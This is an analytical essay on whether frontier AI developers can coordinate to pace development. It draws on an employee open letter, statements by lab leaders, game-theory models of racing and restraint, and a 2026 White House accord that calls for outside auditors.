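"Pacing the Frontier" had 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies when thezvi reproduced its text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories want the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They explain that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They want to be able to slow down but are not calling for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

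The letter asks for the tools that would make conditional promises to slow down possible. Nobody who signed it promised to slow down at a given level of capability, or once a given number of rivals had agreed.

The letter does show how widely people in the industry share the concern. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). thezvi quotes Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Many people at Meta had also signed, and SpaceXAI was the only conspicuous absence.

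The signatories disagree about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. In September, New York state lawmakers similarly called on all frontier laboratories to begin negotiating together immediately on a pacing framework that third parties could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026).

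### What the heads of laboratories have said

Some leaders have come closer to a conditional promise than the letter did. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country also paused, and he said he thought so. On a panel there the same week, Amodei said he was confident that he and Hassabis could work something out if Chinese competition were not a factor. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, which Axios describes as a first for a frontier laboratory.

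OpenAI's leaders have been less specific about rivals. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Neither statement depends on what other companies do.

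None of these remarks specifies how long a pause would last or what evidence would show that the others had paused. They are also personal. Hassabis gave his answer while he ran Google DeepMind, and it does not bind Kavukcuoglu, who has since taken over.

### Thresholds and the missing first mover

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978) that the number of people who join a collective action can depend heavily on who is willing to go first. A developer's threshold is the number of others that must join a pact before it will. The table shows what happens with five developers.

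| Thresholds of the five developers | How many join |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | All five |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | None |
| 0, 1, 3, 3, 4 | Two |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | None |

In the first row, one developer joins without waiting for the others. The developer with a threshold of 1 then joins, which satisfies the next, and so on until all five are in. In the second row, the first developer also waits for one other to join, so nobody does. Four of the five developers have the same thresholds as before, but an outsider might conclude that the industry opposed restraint. If all five were already in the pact, they would all stay, because each would see four others in it.

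In the third row, one company is willing to move first, but no other company will join a pact of two, so it stops growing there. The last row shows what would happen if the head of every company gave Hassabis's answer. Each would pause only if all the others did, so all of them would keep racing.

In the payoff table for racing and restraint, a developer gains 1 by racing whatever the others do, so it has no threshold, and even four partners would not persuade it to hold back. A threshold makes sense only for a company that would rather join the others in restraint than exploit them, or that expects them to stop holding back if it races. A chief executive who says "I would pause if others did" is claiming to run such a company, and rivals cannot easily check that claim.

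### A contract that binds only when everyone has signed

A contract that requires nothing of anyone until every developer has signed can remove the need for someone to move first. To extend the payoff table to five developers, suppose that each gets 1, plus 0.75 for every other developer that restrains, minus 1 if it restrains. As before, everyone gets 3 if all restrain and 1 if all race. A developer that races alone gets 4, and one that restrains alone gets 0.

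If the other four have signed, the fifth developer raises its own payoff from 1 to 3 by signing. If any of the others has not signed, the fifth gets 1 whether or not it signs. A developer therefore never loses by signing. The contract still needs a penalty for breach, because each party would gain 1 by racing once the contract was in force.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the last developer to sign can hold out for better terms. Without its signature the other four lose 2 each, so together they would give up to 8 for it, in money or easier terms. If the holdout could make a single final demand, it might take nearly all of that. If the other four instead bargained as a bloc and split the total surplus of 10 evenly with the holdout, it would gain 5 and each of them 1.25. Every developer would then prefer to sign last, so the signing might never start.

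The holdout would also lose 2 if the deal collapsed, so its threat works only if the others believe it would rather accept that loss than sign on equal terms. Fixing the terms in advance and setting an expiry date for the offer would leave less room for such demands. The drafters could also require fewer signatures, but then a developer may do better by staying out.

| Signatures needed | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
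|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 3.00 | No outsiders |

A pact of two leaves its members worse off than the race, which would give each of them a payoff of 1. With three or four members, the pact is better for them than the race, but outsiders do better than members and have no reason to join. Only a contract that requires all five developers to sign will fail if any one of them refuses.

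Treaties have run into both problems. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Some still have not, so it is not in force. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed only 11 states, provided they accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered, and it took effect in 1989. It dealt with outsiders by restricting trade with them. AI developers have no obvious equivalent unless governments provide one.

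A contract among competitors to slow their product development would also need protection from antitrust law. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, named antitrust as one of the difficulties of a coordinated slowdown.

### Strategies that can read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found a way to make promises conditional without a court. In "Program Equilibrium" (2004), each player submits a computer program to choose on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. One program that works is "if the other program is identical to this one, restrain; otherwise race". Suppose B submits this program in the game from the payoff table.

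| Program that A submits | What B's program does | A gets |
|---|---|---|
| The same as B's | Restrains | 3 |
| Always race | Races | 1 |
| Always restrain | Races | 0 |

A and B each do best by submitting the same program. Two players who meet only once can therefore both hold back, even with no reputation at stake and nobody to punish a breach. Neither is tempted to race while the other holds back, because a player that changes its program to race also changes what the other program does.

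But the programs have to match exactly. If the two sides write the same rule in slightly different words, both programs race. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust version in "Robust Program Equilibrium" (2019). With a small probability *e*, his program restrains outright. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one program in the chain restrains outright and every earlier one copies it. When *e* is 0.05, the chain is 20 programs long on average. A rival that always races can exploit the program only when the program restrains outright, so the rival gets 1 + (3 × 0.05) = 1.15 on average, much less than the 3 it would get by restraining.

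### Making disclosure conditional as well

Tennenholtz's players know each other's payoffs, but AI developers don't know how strong their rivals' unreleased models are. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds this kind of private information. In its model, a party commits to what it will do and to whom it will disclose its private information, and it can make both depend on the others' commitments.

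In the inspection problem in arms control, a country could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong, but inspectors would also discover its weak point, so it refuses and the war happens. If the country could open its bases only to a rival that was already bound not to exploit what the inspectors found, it would have no reason to refuse.

The main theorem specifies which outcomes such commitments can sustain. An outcome has to meet two conditions:

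- It is feasible, meaning that the parties could produce it with some joint plan based on everything they all know.
- Each party, knowing only its own secrets, expects at least as much as it could secure if all the others pooled their information and acted together to hold its payoff down.

Every outcome that meets both conditions is an equilibrium of the game, including every efficient one that does. No other outcome is.

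In the proof, each party commits to telling its secrets to everyone who has made the agreed commitment, and to carrying out the joint plan if they all have. If one party has committed to something else, the others share their secrets only with each other and punish that party. By the second condition, it then gets no more than it would have got by going along.

In the hidden-lead example, B did not know whether A had a much stronger unreleased model, which would give A 3 in a race. B made a low offer, and three times in ten A refused and they raced. Suppose instead that A gets 3.5 of the 6 if it proves that it has the lead, and 1 if it cannot. A then gets more than it would in a race if it has the lead, and the same as before if it does not. B's average rises from 3.5 to 4.25, because it gets 5 seven times in ten and 2.5 three times in ten.

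If A is weak, it would want to pass as strong under this plan, so the plan works only if A cannot fake the proof of its strength. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges (2013) assumed no such proof was available, and therefore covered only outcomes in which nobody gains by lying. If A is strong, it also has to be sure that B won't copy the model A shows it. If copying would lower A's payoff by more than 0.5, A would rather race.

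The theorem rests on strong assumptions. All parties start with the same beliefs about how likely each secret is. They can prove their secrets and read one another's commitments, which nobody can alter. They commit simultaneously and can all see a random signal they trust, in case the plan involves taking turns or drawing lots. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that neither human institutions nor AI systems today have this degree of transparency and ability to commit. They offer the result as an ideal for designers of AI agents to work towards.

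They also show how to build such commitments as programs, using a variant of Oesterheld's method. A cheat can exploit these programs slightly, because they sometimes cooperate unconditionally. If they do so 1 per cent of the time and the largest possible payoff is 4, the cheat gains at most about 0.08.

### Agreeing on a milder failure

The theorem does not determine which outcome the parties will choose. Racing is also an equilibrium, as are many unequal deals, so two sides could each commit to a different division and end up with no deal. In "Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing" (2021), Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer try to reduce the harm in such cases. In their model, two parties bargain through delegates and cannot predict how the delegates will bargain. Before the talks begin, the parties agree to replace the worst result with a milder one.

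Suppose the delegates of A and B fail to agree a quarter of the time, and the companies then race and get 1 each. When the delegates agree, they divide 6, and each company averages 3. Each company's expected payoff is (0.75 × 3) + (0.25 × 1) = 2.5. The companies might agree beforehand that if the talks failed, they would race but still share warnings about dangerous behaviour in their models, which would give each company 1.5. If the delegates bargained exactly as before, each company's expected payoff would rise to 2.625.

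That condition is hard to meet, because a delegate who knows that failure has milder consequences may hold out for more. If the chance of failure rose above one third, both companies would expect less than the original 2.5. The improvement is safe only if the delegates treat the milder result as they would have treated the harsh one. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates play two games in the same way when the games have the same structure. Engineers might be able to build an AI agent that does this. A human negotiator would know the difference, though a company could weaken the incentive to hold out by cutting the negotiator's bonus as much for a mild failure as for a harsh one.

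Replacing the harsh result is attractive because it only requires the companies to agree that one kind of failure is worse for both of them than another, even if they disagree about who deserves what.

### Commitments made before the bargaining starts

All of these models let the parties commit only once, simultaneously. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) drops that assumption. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, go through two phases. The second begins when each knows the other's final choice of program. The programs then exchange demands and report what they will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide what is in dispute. If not, each carries out its fallback, which may be to fight.

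In the first phase, an agent can make a partial commitment, which rules out some programs without choosing one. Alice might commit never to accept less than half, or hand her decisions to a successor that engineers have trained to bargain impartially. She can keep learning and choose among the remaining programs later. She can also decide how much to find out about Bob's commitments, or spend the time thinking.

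DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that there is no private information in Fearon's sense and that only two agents interact. His model also leaves out the human developers' own choices. He does not assume that the agents settle into an equilibrium, or even that their beliefs about each other are accurate.

When commitments can come at different times, a party may rush to make one first. Suppose A visibly binds itself to take 3.5 of a surplus of 4 before B has done anything. B does best to accept the remaining 0.5, because otherwise it gets nothing. Both parties can foresee this, so each wants to commit before the other. Each may then commit before it has thought the matter through or looked at what the other has done, and if both demand 3.5, they get nothing. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in 2019 as the problem of "commitment races". Unlike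 in the failed commitment attempts discussed earlier, the damage here comes from haste and can occur even if both commitments succeed.

Alice might protect herself by refusing to learn of Bob's commitment until she has made her own. If Bob knows this, he gains nothing by rushing to commit to a high demand. But Bob can also refuse to learn of hers, and then neither adjusts to the other. Alice could instead make a conditional commitment, announcing that she will split evenly with anyone who waits and refuse any unequal demand from anyone who doesn't. This deters Bob only if he hears of it before he commits, so Alice has to announce it quickly.

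Companies are less exposed to this than AI agents, because boards act slowly and can usually reverse their decisions. But companies can still commit themselves through spending. Altman mentions "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" and presents it as a way to spread prosperity. Whatever the motive, a company with large bills for computing power loses more from a pause, and could use this to argue that its rivals should accept a longer pause than it does. A company that expected talks on pacing would therefore have a reason to sign such contracts before the talks began. If companies start using AI agents to negotiate, the danger would be closer to the one in the theory.

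### What companies, contracts and auditors can supply

| What the theory requires | Which idea needs it | How close developers could come |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing binds until all have signed** | All-or-none contract | An ordinary contract can do this, if antitrust law allows it |
| **Each side can read the other's strategy** | Program equilibrium; conditional disclosure | They can publish policies and contracts, but not a board's intentions |
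| **Nobody can change strategy afterwards** | Program equilibrium; conditional disclosure | Penalties and notice periods help; courts are slow |
| **Nobody can fake a disclosure** | Conditional disclosure | Auditors can confirm what they see, but not that a company has shown them everything |
| **Delegates ignore a milder fallback** | Safe Pareto improvements | Doubtful with human negotiators |

Of these, the all-or-none contract needs the fewest new mechanisms. Five companies that sign one contract are roughly like players that submit identical programs, since each can read what the others have agreed to do. But a program runs as written, while a company's managers can change their minds about following the contract, as Anthropic did about its pause pledge. A penalty can partly make up for the lack of automatic enforcement. Each company could deposit money with a third party, which would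 pay it to the others if an auditor found a breach. The auditor's finding would have to trigger the payment without a court ruling, because a court case could outlast several generations of models.

An auditor could also make disclosure conditional. Two companies could each give the same auditor a figure for their strongest unreleased model, and neither would learn the other's figure until both had reported. The auditor could instead release only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the gap was more than two months. METR already works inside Anthropic and has an assignment at OpenAI. But it keeps its Anthropic team's work from its other staff, so both companies would have to approve an exception for that one answer.

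DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine a stricter version for AI agents. Copies of the two agents would meet in a sealed box, read each other's code and report only what both sides' commitments allowed. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a modest human equivalent among its protocols, a secure on-site environment. It also lists disclosures of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", because assessors who have seen one company's methods will still remember them when they assess another.

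## Racing or pacing: whether restraint can hold without a contract

A binding contract between AI developers would need penalties, an auditor and antitrust clearance. Companies that compete repeatedly may be able to show restraint without one. Each can hold back as long as its rivals do and start racing if a rival does, and no court has to enforce that threat. But the threat deters a rival only if the company would notice cheating soon enough and the rival would lose more from a renewed race than it had gained by cheating.

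### Playing the payoff table every month

Suppose developers A and B play the game in the payoff table for racing and restraint every month. A payoff one month from now is worth *d* times as much as the same payoff today. Both restrain until one discovers a breach by the other, and then both race permanently. Let *L* be the *detection lag*, the number of months between a breach and its discovery.

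A cheat gets 4 instead of 3 for *L* months, and then 1 instead of 3 for ever. In today's terms it gains (1 − *d*<sup>*L*</sup>)/(1 − *d*) and loses 2*d*<sup>*L*</sup>/(1 − *d*). Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

*d*<sup>*L*</sup> ≥ 1/3.

| Detection lag | Smallest *d* at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.33 |
| 6 months | 0.83 |
| 12 months | 0.91 |

If *d* reflected only ordinary interest rates, these conditions would be easy to meet. A company that discounted the future by 10 per cent a year could tolerate a lag of more than ten years. But *d* also has to reflect the chance that the arrangement will last another month. If there is a one-in-ten chance each month that a breakthrough, a new law or a new competitor makes the arrangement worthless, *d* is at most 0.9, and restraint can hold with a lag of ten months but not eleven.

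A permanent race is a harsher punishment than the companies need. When the lag is one month, a single month of racing is enough to deter cheating if *d* is at least 0.5, because a company that cheats gains 1 and then loses 2. A short punishment also does less damage if it follows a false alarm. Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, since racing every month is also an equilibrium. In the simulated races described earlier, people saw every move their opponent made and still developed unsafely more than half the time.

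Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, derives a similar condition for AI developers subject to random audits, each of which catches a cheat 80 per cent of the time. With the payoffs in the table, if auditors catch a cheat with probability *q* each month, restraint holds when *d* is at least 1/(1 + 2*q*). Auditing every company every month makes *q* 0.8, so *d* has to be at least 0.38. If auditors pick one of five companies each month, *q* falls to 0.16 and *d* has to be at least 0.76. Young gives only a sketch of a proof, and it relies on a theorem that assumes players see every move, although the audits in the model miss one cheat in five.

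A more serious limitation of the payoff table is that every month starts afresh. A company that cheats for six months collects an extra 1 each month and is then level with its rival again. In reality, it would probably be ahead by then and might stay ahead.

### A race in which progress accumulates

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) build this lasting advantage into their model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Responding to Amodei's call for pacing, they ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government.

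Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so pausing keeps capability where it is. The *capability frontier* is the capability of the leading company. The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than racing.

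There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, whichever company caused it. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because existing models remain too capable until the threshold catches up.

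A company's profit grows at a rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β for each unit of its rival's. If both advance together, each one's profit grows at a rate α − β for each unit.

A company that follows the racing strategy develops at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on where the companies stand:

- If they are level and below the threshold, they race up to it and then advance with it at speed *g*.
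- If they are level and somewhat above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, waiting would cost them too much, so they race.
- If one is behind, it races to catch up. The leader chooses the best moment to stop and wait, which may be never.

### How dangerous the race has to be

In a simple case, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Capability is measured in years of racing. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.2, profits grow by 0.1 a year when both companies race. The threshold moves at half racing speed (*g* = 0.5), the companies discount the future at 0.15 a year, and both start at the threshold.

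If both pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 a year without risk. Each company's future is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times its current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow at 0.1 a year, but the companies face a hazard λ, and each company's future is worth

1/(0.15 − 0.10 + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ).

This is less than 10 once λ is above 0.05, which is roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year.

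The comparison shows only which outcome both companies would prefer if they had to do the same thing. That preference alone does not make pacing an equilibrium. In the original payoff table, joint restraint also beats a joint race, yet each developer races anyway. Whether pacing is an equilibrium depends on what a company could get by racing while its rival paced, and on how the rival would respond.

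Fudenberg and Koh work this out for strategies that depend only on the companies' current capabilities and the position of the threshold. They find two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, which are 0.05 and 0.15 here.

| Hazard | Which strategies are equilibria | Value of joint racing, at one hazard in the range |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.05** | Racing; lasting joint pacing is impossible | 14.3 when λ is 0.02 |
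| **0.05 to 0.15** | Racing and pacing | 6.7 when λ is 0.10 |
| **Above 0.15** | Pacing; racing whatever happens is not an equilibrium | 4.0 when λ is 0.20 |

A company that slows from racing to the speed of the threshold gives up 1 − *g* units of progress a year. If its rival slows too, each company loses only α − β in profit growth per unit given up, and the lower cutoff comes from comparing this loss with the danger avoided. If the rival keeps racing, the company loses α per unit. Above the upper cutoff, the race is so dangerous that a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

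At the lower cutoff, the joint comparison gives the right answer, but only because each company sees the other's speed at once. A company that starts racing gains nothing before its rival responds, so it has just swapped joint pacing for a joint race. The punishment from the monthly game also works here. If both companies threaten to race forever after any departure from pacing, and the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, pacing holds whenever it is worth at least as much as racing.

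Restraint therefore depends on how dangerous the race is for the companies themselves, and a risk they can tolerate may be terrible for everyone else. With λ at 0.04, both companies race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is 33 per cent. The model leaves out harm to the public. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took some of that harm into account.

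Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier, because a company that stays with the threshold gives up less growth. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75, both cutoffs would halve, to 0.025 and 0.075. More patience also helps if the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, because a patient company gives more weight to the dangerous later years of a race.

### What the companies expect of each other

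Between the two cutoffs, a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, a leader is slightly ahead at the safety threshold and considers slowing down to let its rival catch up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that slowing down is then worth 0.3396 times the leader's current yearly profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately.

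The difference is only 1.5 per cent. By the paper's formulas, slowing down is worth about 0.370 if the rival settles into pacing once it has caught up. A leader would do better to slow down if it thought the chance of this was more than about one in six. The numbers are invented, but they show that a company can rationally offer restraint without being confident that its rival will do the same, as long as it can quickly see what the rival does.

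Expectations matter more when a company cannot undo its restraint. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company that stops can never start again. Each company fears that its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop, and news that one has stopped reaches the other after a random delay. In the paper's main example, the race is so dangerous that stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever.

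If the news takes two periods on average, the formulas give two critical levels of trust, where trust is the chance each company assigns to its rival being rational. Below about 9 per cent, both companies race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between about 9 and 17 per cent, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. Above about 17 per cent, a rational company is willing to stop first, and the chance that two rational companies race forever shrinks quickly as trust grows. These levels are low because the danger is so extreme, and a milder hazard would require more trust.

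Better monitoring can make matters worse in this model. Suppose each company sees an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If news that one company has stopped takes more than about 2.3 periods on average to reach the other, both may stop together. With an average lag between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each would rather keep racing until it has seen the other stop, so they race until disaster. Below about 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival would follow almost at once. If the average lag exceeds 15 periods, racing for ever is an equilibrium however much the companies trust each other.

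### When rivals see progress late

AI developers do not see each other's speed immediately. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* later assumes that a new model becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only after a fixed lag *L*. A company that abandons pacing can race unseen for that long and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps even if its rival starts racing on finding out.

When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible at any lag. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold at any lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worth the lead. Between the cutoffs, pacing is an equilibrium only up to a critical lag, as Fudenberg and Koh show. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag. In the worked case, the critical lag depends on the hazard as follows.

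| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.055 | 6 months |
| 0.06 | 1 year |
| 0.07 | 2 years |
| 0.10 | 5.8 years |

The gap between Anthropic's best internal model and its public one was about seven weeks of progress, which would be well within all of these limits. But the worked case assumes that profits grow by only 10 per cent a year when both companies race. If growth, danger and impatience were all ten times as high, each limit would be a tenth as long. The one-year limit would shrink to about five weeks, which is shorter than the seven-week gap.

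It is also unrealistic to assume that a hidden model does neither good nor harm until its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If hidden models can cause disasters, a company that cheats faces the danger sooner, which makes cheating less attractive. But companies also use hidden models to speed up their research, so a cheating company's lead could grow faster than this assumption allows. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much of the research AI does.

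Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by revealing progress before release. To do this, evaluators would have to tell rivals promptly when a company sped up, which is far more than METR's published study of Anthropic does.

### A ceiling on the danger, with conditions

Companies can also follow strategies that depend on everything that has happened so far, which allows many more outcomes. Fudenberg and Koh put an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date across all these outcomes. Their argument starts with the payoff a company can guarantee itself by pausing. Its rival would also lose everything in a disaster, so the rival has its own reason to let safety catch up, which protects the company that paused. Because both companies know this protection will be available later, pausing earlier is also safer than it first appeared. Repeating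 the argument raises the payoff each company can guarantee itself, up to a limit.

In any equilibrium, each company must get at least what it can secure in this way, which limits how much danger there can be. Suppose each company can secure 8, and the two could average at most 10 if nothing went wrong. The chance of an immediate disaster then cannot be above 20 per cent, because a higher risk would bring their average below 8. A later disaster reduces the total less, so its probability can be higher.

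The result requires the discount rate to be above α and the threshold to move at more than half of racing speed. The worked case meets neither condition. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that at low hazards every equilibrium is a permanent race, but this again requires very impatient companies. In the worked case, the discount rate and the hazard would have to total more than 1.3 a year, but they total at most 0.2. So for patient companies, these proofs do not establish how much danger an equilibrium could involve or whether any arrangement could produce restraint at a low hazard.

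Cooperation between companies may also be less safe than pacing. With the hazard at 0.10, the worked case has an equilibrium in which the two companies take turns racing while the other waits. Both prefer this to pacing, because each gains enough from its own turns to accept its rival's. During some of these turns, the frontier runs ahead of the safety threshold. In the original payoff table, taking turns was worse for both companies than joint restraint, but that result depended on the numbers used. Two companies that learned to trust each other might therefore agree on something more dangerous than the public would want.

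### Earlier models of the race

"Racing to the Precipice" (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and risk-taking wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of disaster. Additional teams, and more hostility between them, can make the race more dangerous. Because teams can't respond to each other's choices, the model can explain why they cut corners but not how threats of future racing could stop them.

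In "Safety Not Guaranteed" (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe added time by modelling states that race to use a risky technology but can each learn more by waiting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) returns to a choice between racing and pausing, made by two states, but allows for winning to do the winner more harm than good. If it does, a state may pause out of self-interest, without any threat or promise. Companies above the upper cutoff are in a similar position, although even there a company level with a racing rival cannot make itself safer by slowing down.

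### More than two companies

Several assumptions in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* favour restraint, including the number of companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models any number of laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Each chooses how much of its computing power to put into making models more capable. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts in every field.

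With three laboratories racing, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common limit that maximised the laboratories' joint payoff would extend it to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the value of arriving early so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore doesn't predict how hard companies race, but it does show how the result changes when other conditions change.

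| Number of laboratories | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |

If one of three laboratories slows to the common limit alone, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. That drop is about a quarter of the reduction if the limit bound all three. Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to keep to the common limit would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. But this conclusion follows from the model's assumption that laboratories choose their research shares only once, so none can punish another for cheating. It is not evidence against restraint among laboratories that interact repeatedly.

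Adding companies to the monthly game need not change the condition on *d*. In the five-developer version of the payoff table, a company that races alone still gains 1, and it still loses 2 in each later month if the others respond by racing. But false alarms are a bigger problem in a larger group. If each company has a 2 per cent chance of being wrongly accused each month, and any accusation restarts the race, two companies can expect about 25 months of restraint and five can expect about ten.

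Gan also describes a way to slow the race without punishment. If every laboratory immediately published its discoveries about capability, none could get ahead, so none would have a competitive reason to hurry, and in the model all slow to the common pace. This works only if publication is complete and immediate, because a laboratory that withheld its best ideas would regain the advantage of speed. Foreign rivals could also read what the laboratories published.

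### A hazard that nobody knows

Both companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree on how dangerous the race is. If they disagree, the more optimistic company can cause both to race. Suppose that, in the worked case, A puts the hazard at 0.04 and B puts it at 0.10. By A's estimate, racing is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.04), or 11.1, while pacing is worth 10, so A races. B would prefer to pace, but A's models would be above the safety threshold whatever B did. Slowing down would reduce B's profit without making B any safer, so B races too.

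Disagreement on this scale is likely. Besides the 75 per cent, Gan tries a risk of 25 per cent, taken from another group of forecasters, and cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. These figures are estimates of somewhat different things, but a chief executive could find respectable support for almost any of them. Evidence that narrowed the range could do more for restraint than a promise would if it showed the danger to be high, but it would remove the companies' own reason to hold back if it showed the danger to be low.

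### Safety that depends on the companies

In the model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the companies do, but in practice they do much of the research that raises it. When Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge, it argued that a developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. If pacing slowed the threshold's rise from 0.5 to 0.25 of racing speed in the worked case, the lower cutoff would increase from 0.05 to 0.075, and companies could no longer sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.06.

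More safety work makes speed less risky, so laboratories race harder and lose part of the safety benefit. In Gan's model, when every laboratory's safety work rises from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the laboratories increase research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 per cent. With the same safety work and a common limit on research, the risk would be about 4 per cent.

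### Companies outside the arrangement

In Young's model, new developers appear at random, about once every 20 rounds, but the condition for cooperation does not account for them. In the monthly game, a 5 per cent chance each month that a newcomer ends the restraint has the same effect as impatience. With a detection lag of 12 months, it raises the smallest *d* at which restraint holds from 0.91 to 0.96.

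If an outsider already exists, pacing can last roughly until it catches up. Suppose two companies pace at half speed while a third, one year of racing behind them, develops at full speed. The third company closes half a year's progress every year and reaches the frontier after two years. From then on its models determine the danger, and the other two have no reason to hold back. With the hazard at 0.10, two years of pacing followed by a race is worth about 7.3 to each of the two, even if the outsider takes none of their customers. That is more than the 6.7 they would get by racing from the start, but well short of 10. If the outsider began two years behind instead of one, pacing could last four years and would be worth about 7.8. Amodei's case for export controls rests on similar reasoning.

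## The White House accord and the planned standards body: enforcement from outside

Companies that keep each other in check by threatening to race have to detect cheating themselves, and they can punish it only by giving up their own restraint. An outside body could detect and punish cheating for them. In the autumn of 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for outside auditors, and three of them were planning a standards authority. Neither the accord nor the planned authority had a penalty likely to make a company give up a valuable lead.

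### Six signatures and four layers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is one page long. President Trump calls AI "super intelligence" and has told federal agencies to use the term. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

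The accord calls for four layers of control inside each company:

- Technical controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses whether the controls work as intended.
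- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the team and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

None of this limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may develop it. The auditor's task is also narrow, and a company could pass with lax controls that worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor and no single method of testing, though the signatories promise to meet regularly and develop standards. The fourth layer may be weak at companies with a dominant shareholder, such as Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace directors who displease him.

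The accord is voluntary, and the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". Zuckerberg called it a starting point for standards across the industry, and the accord's text allows its measures to become law later.

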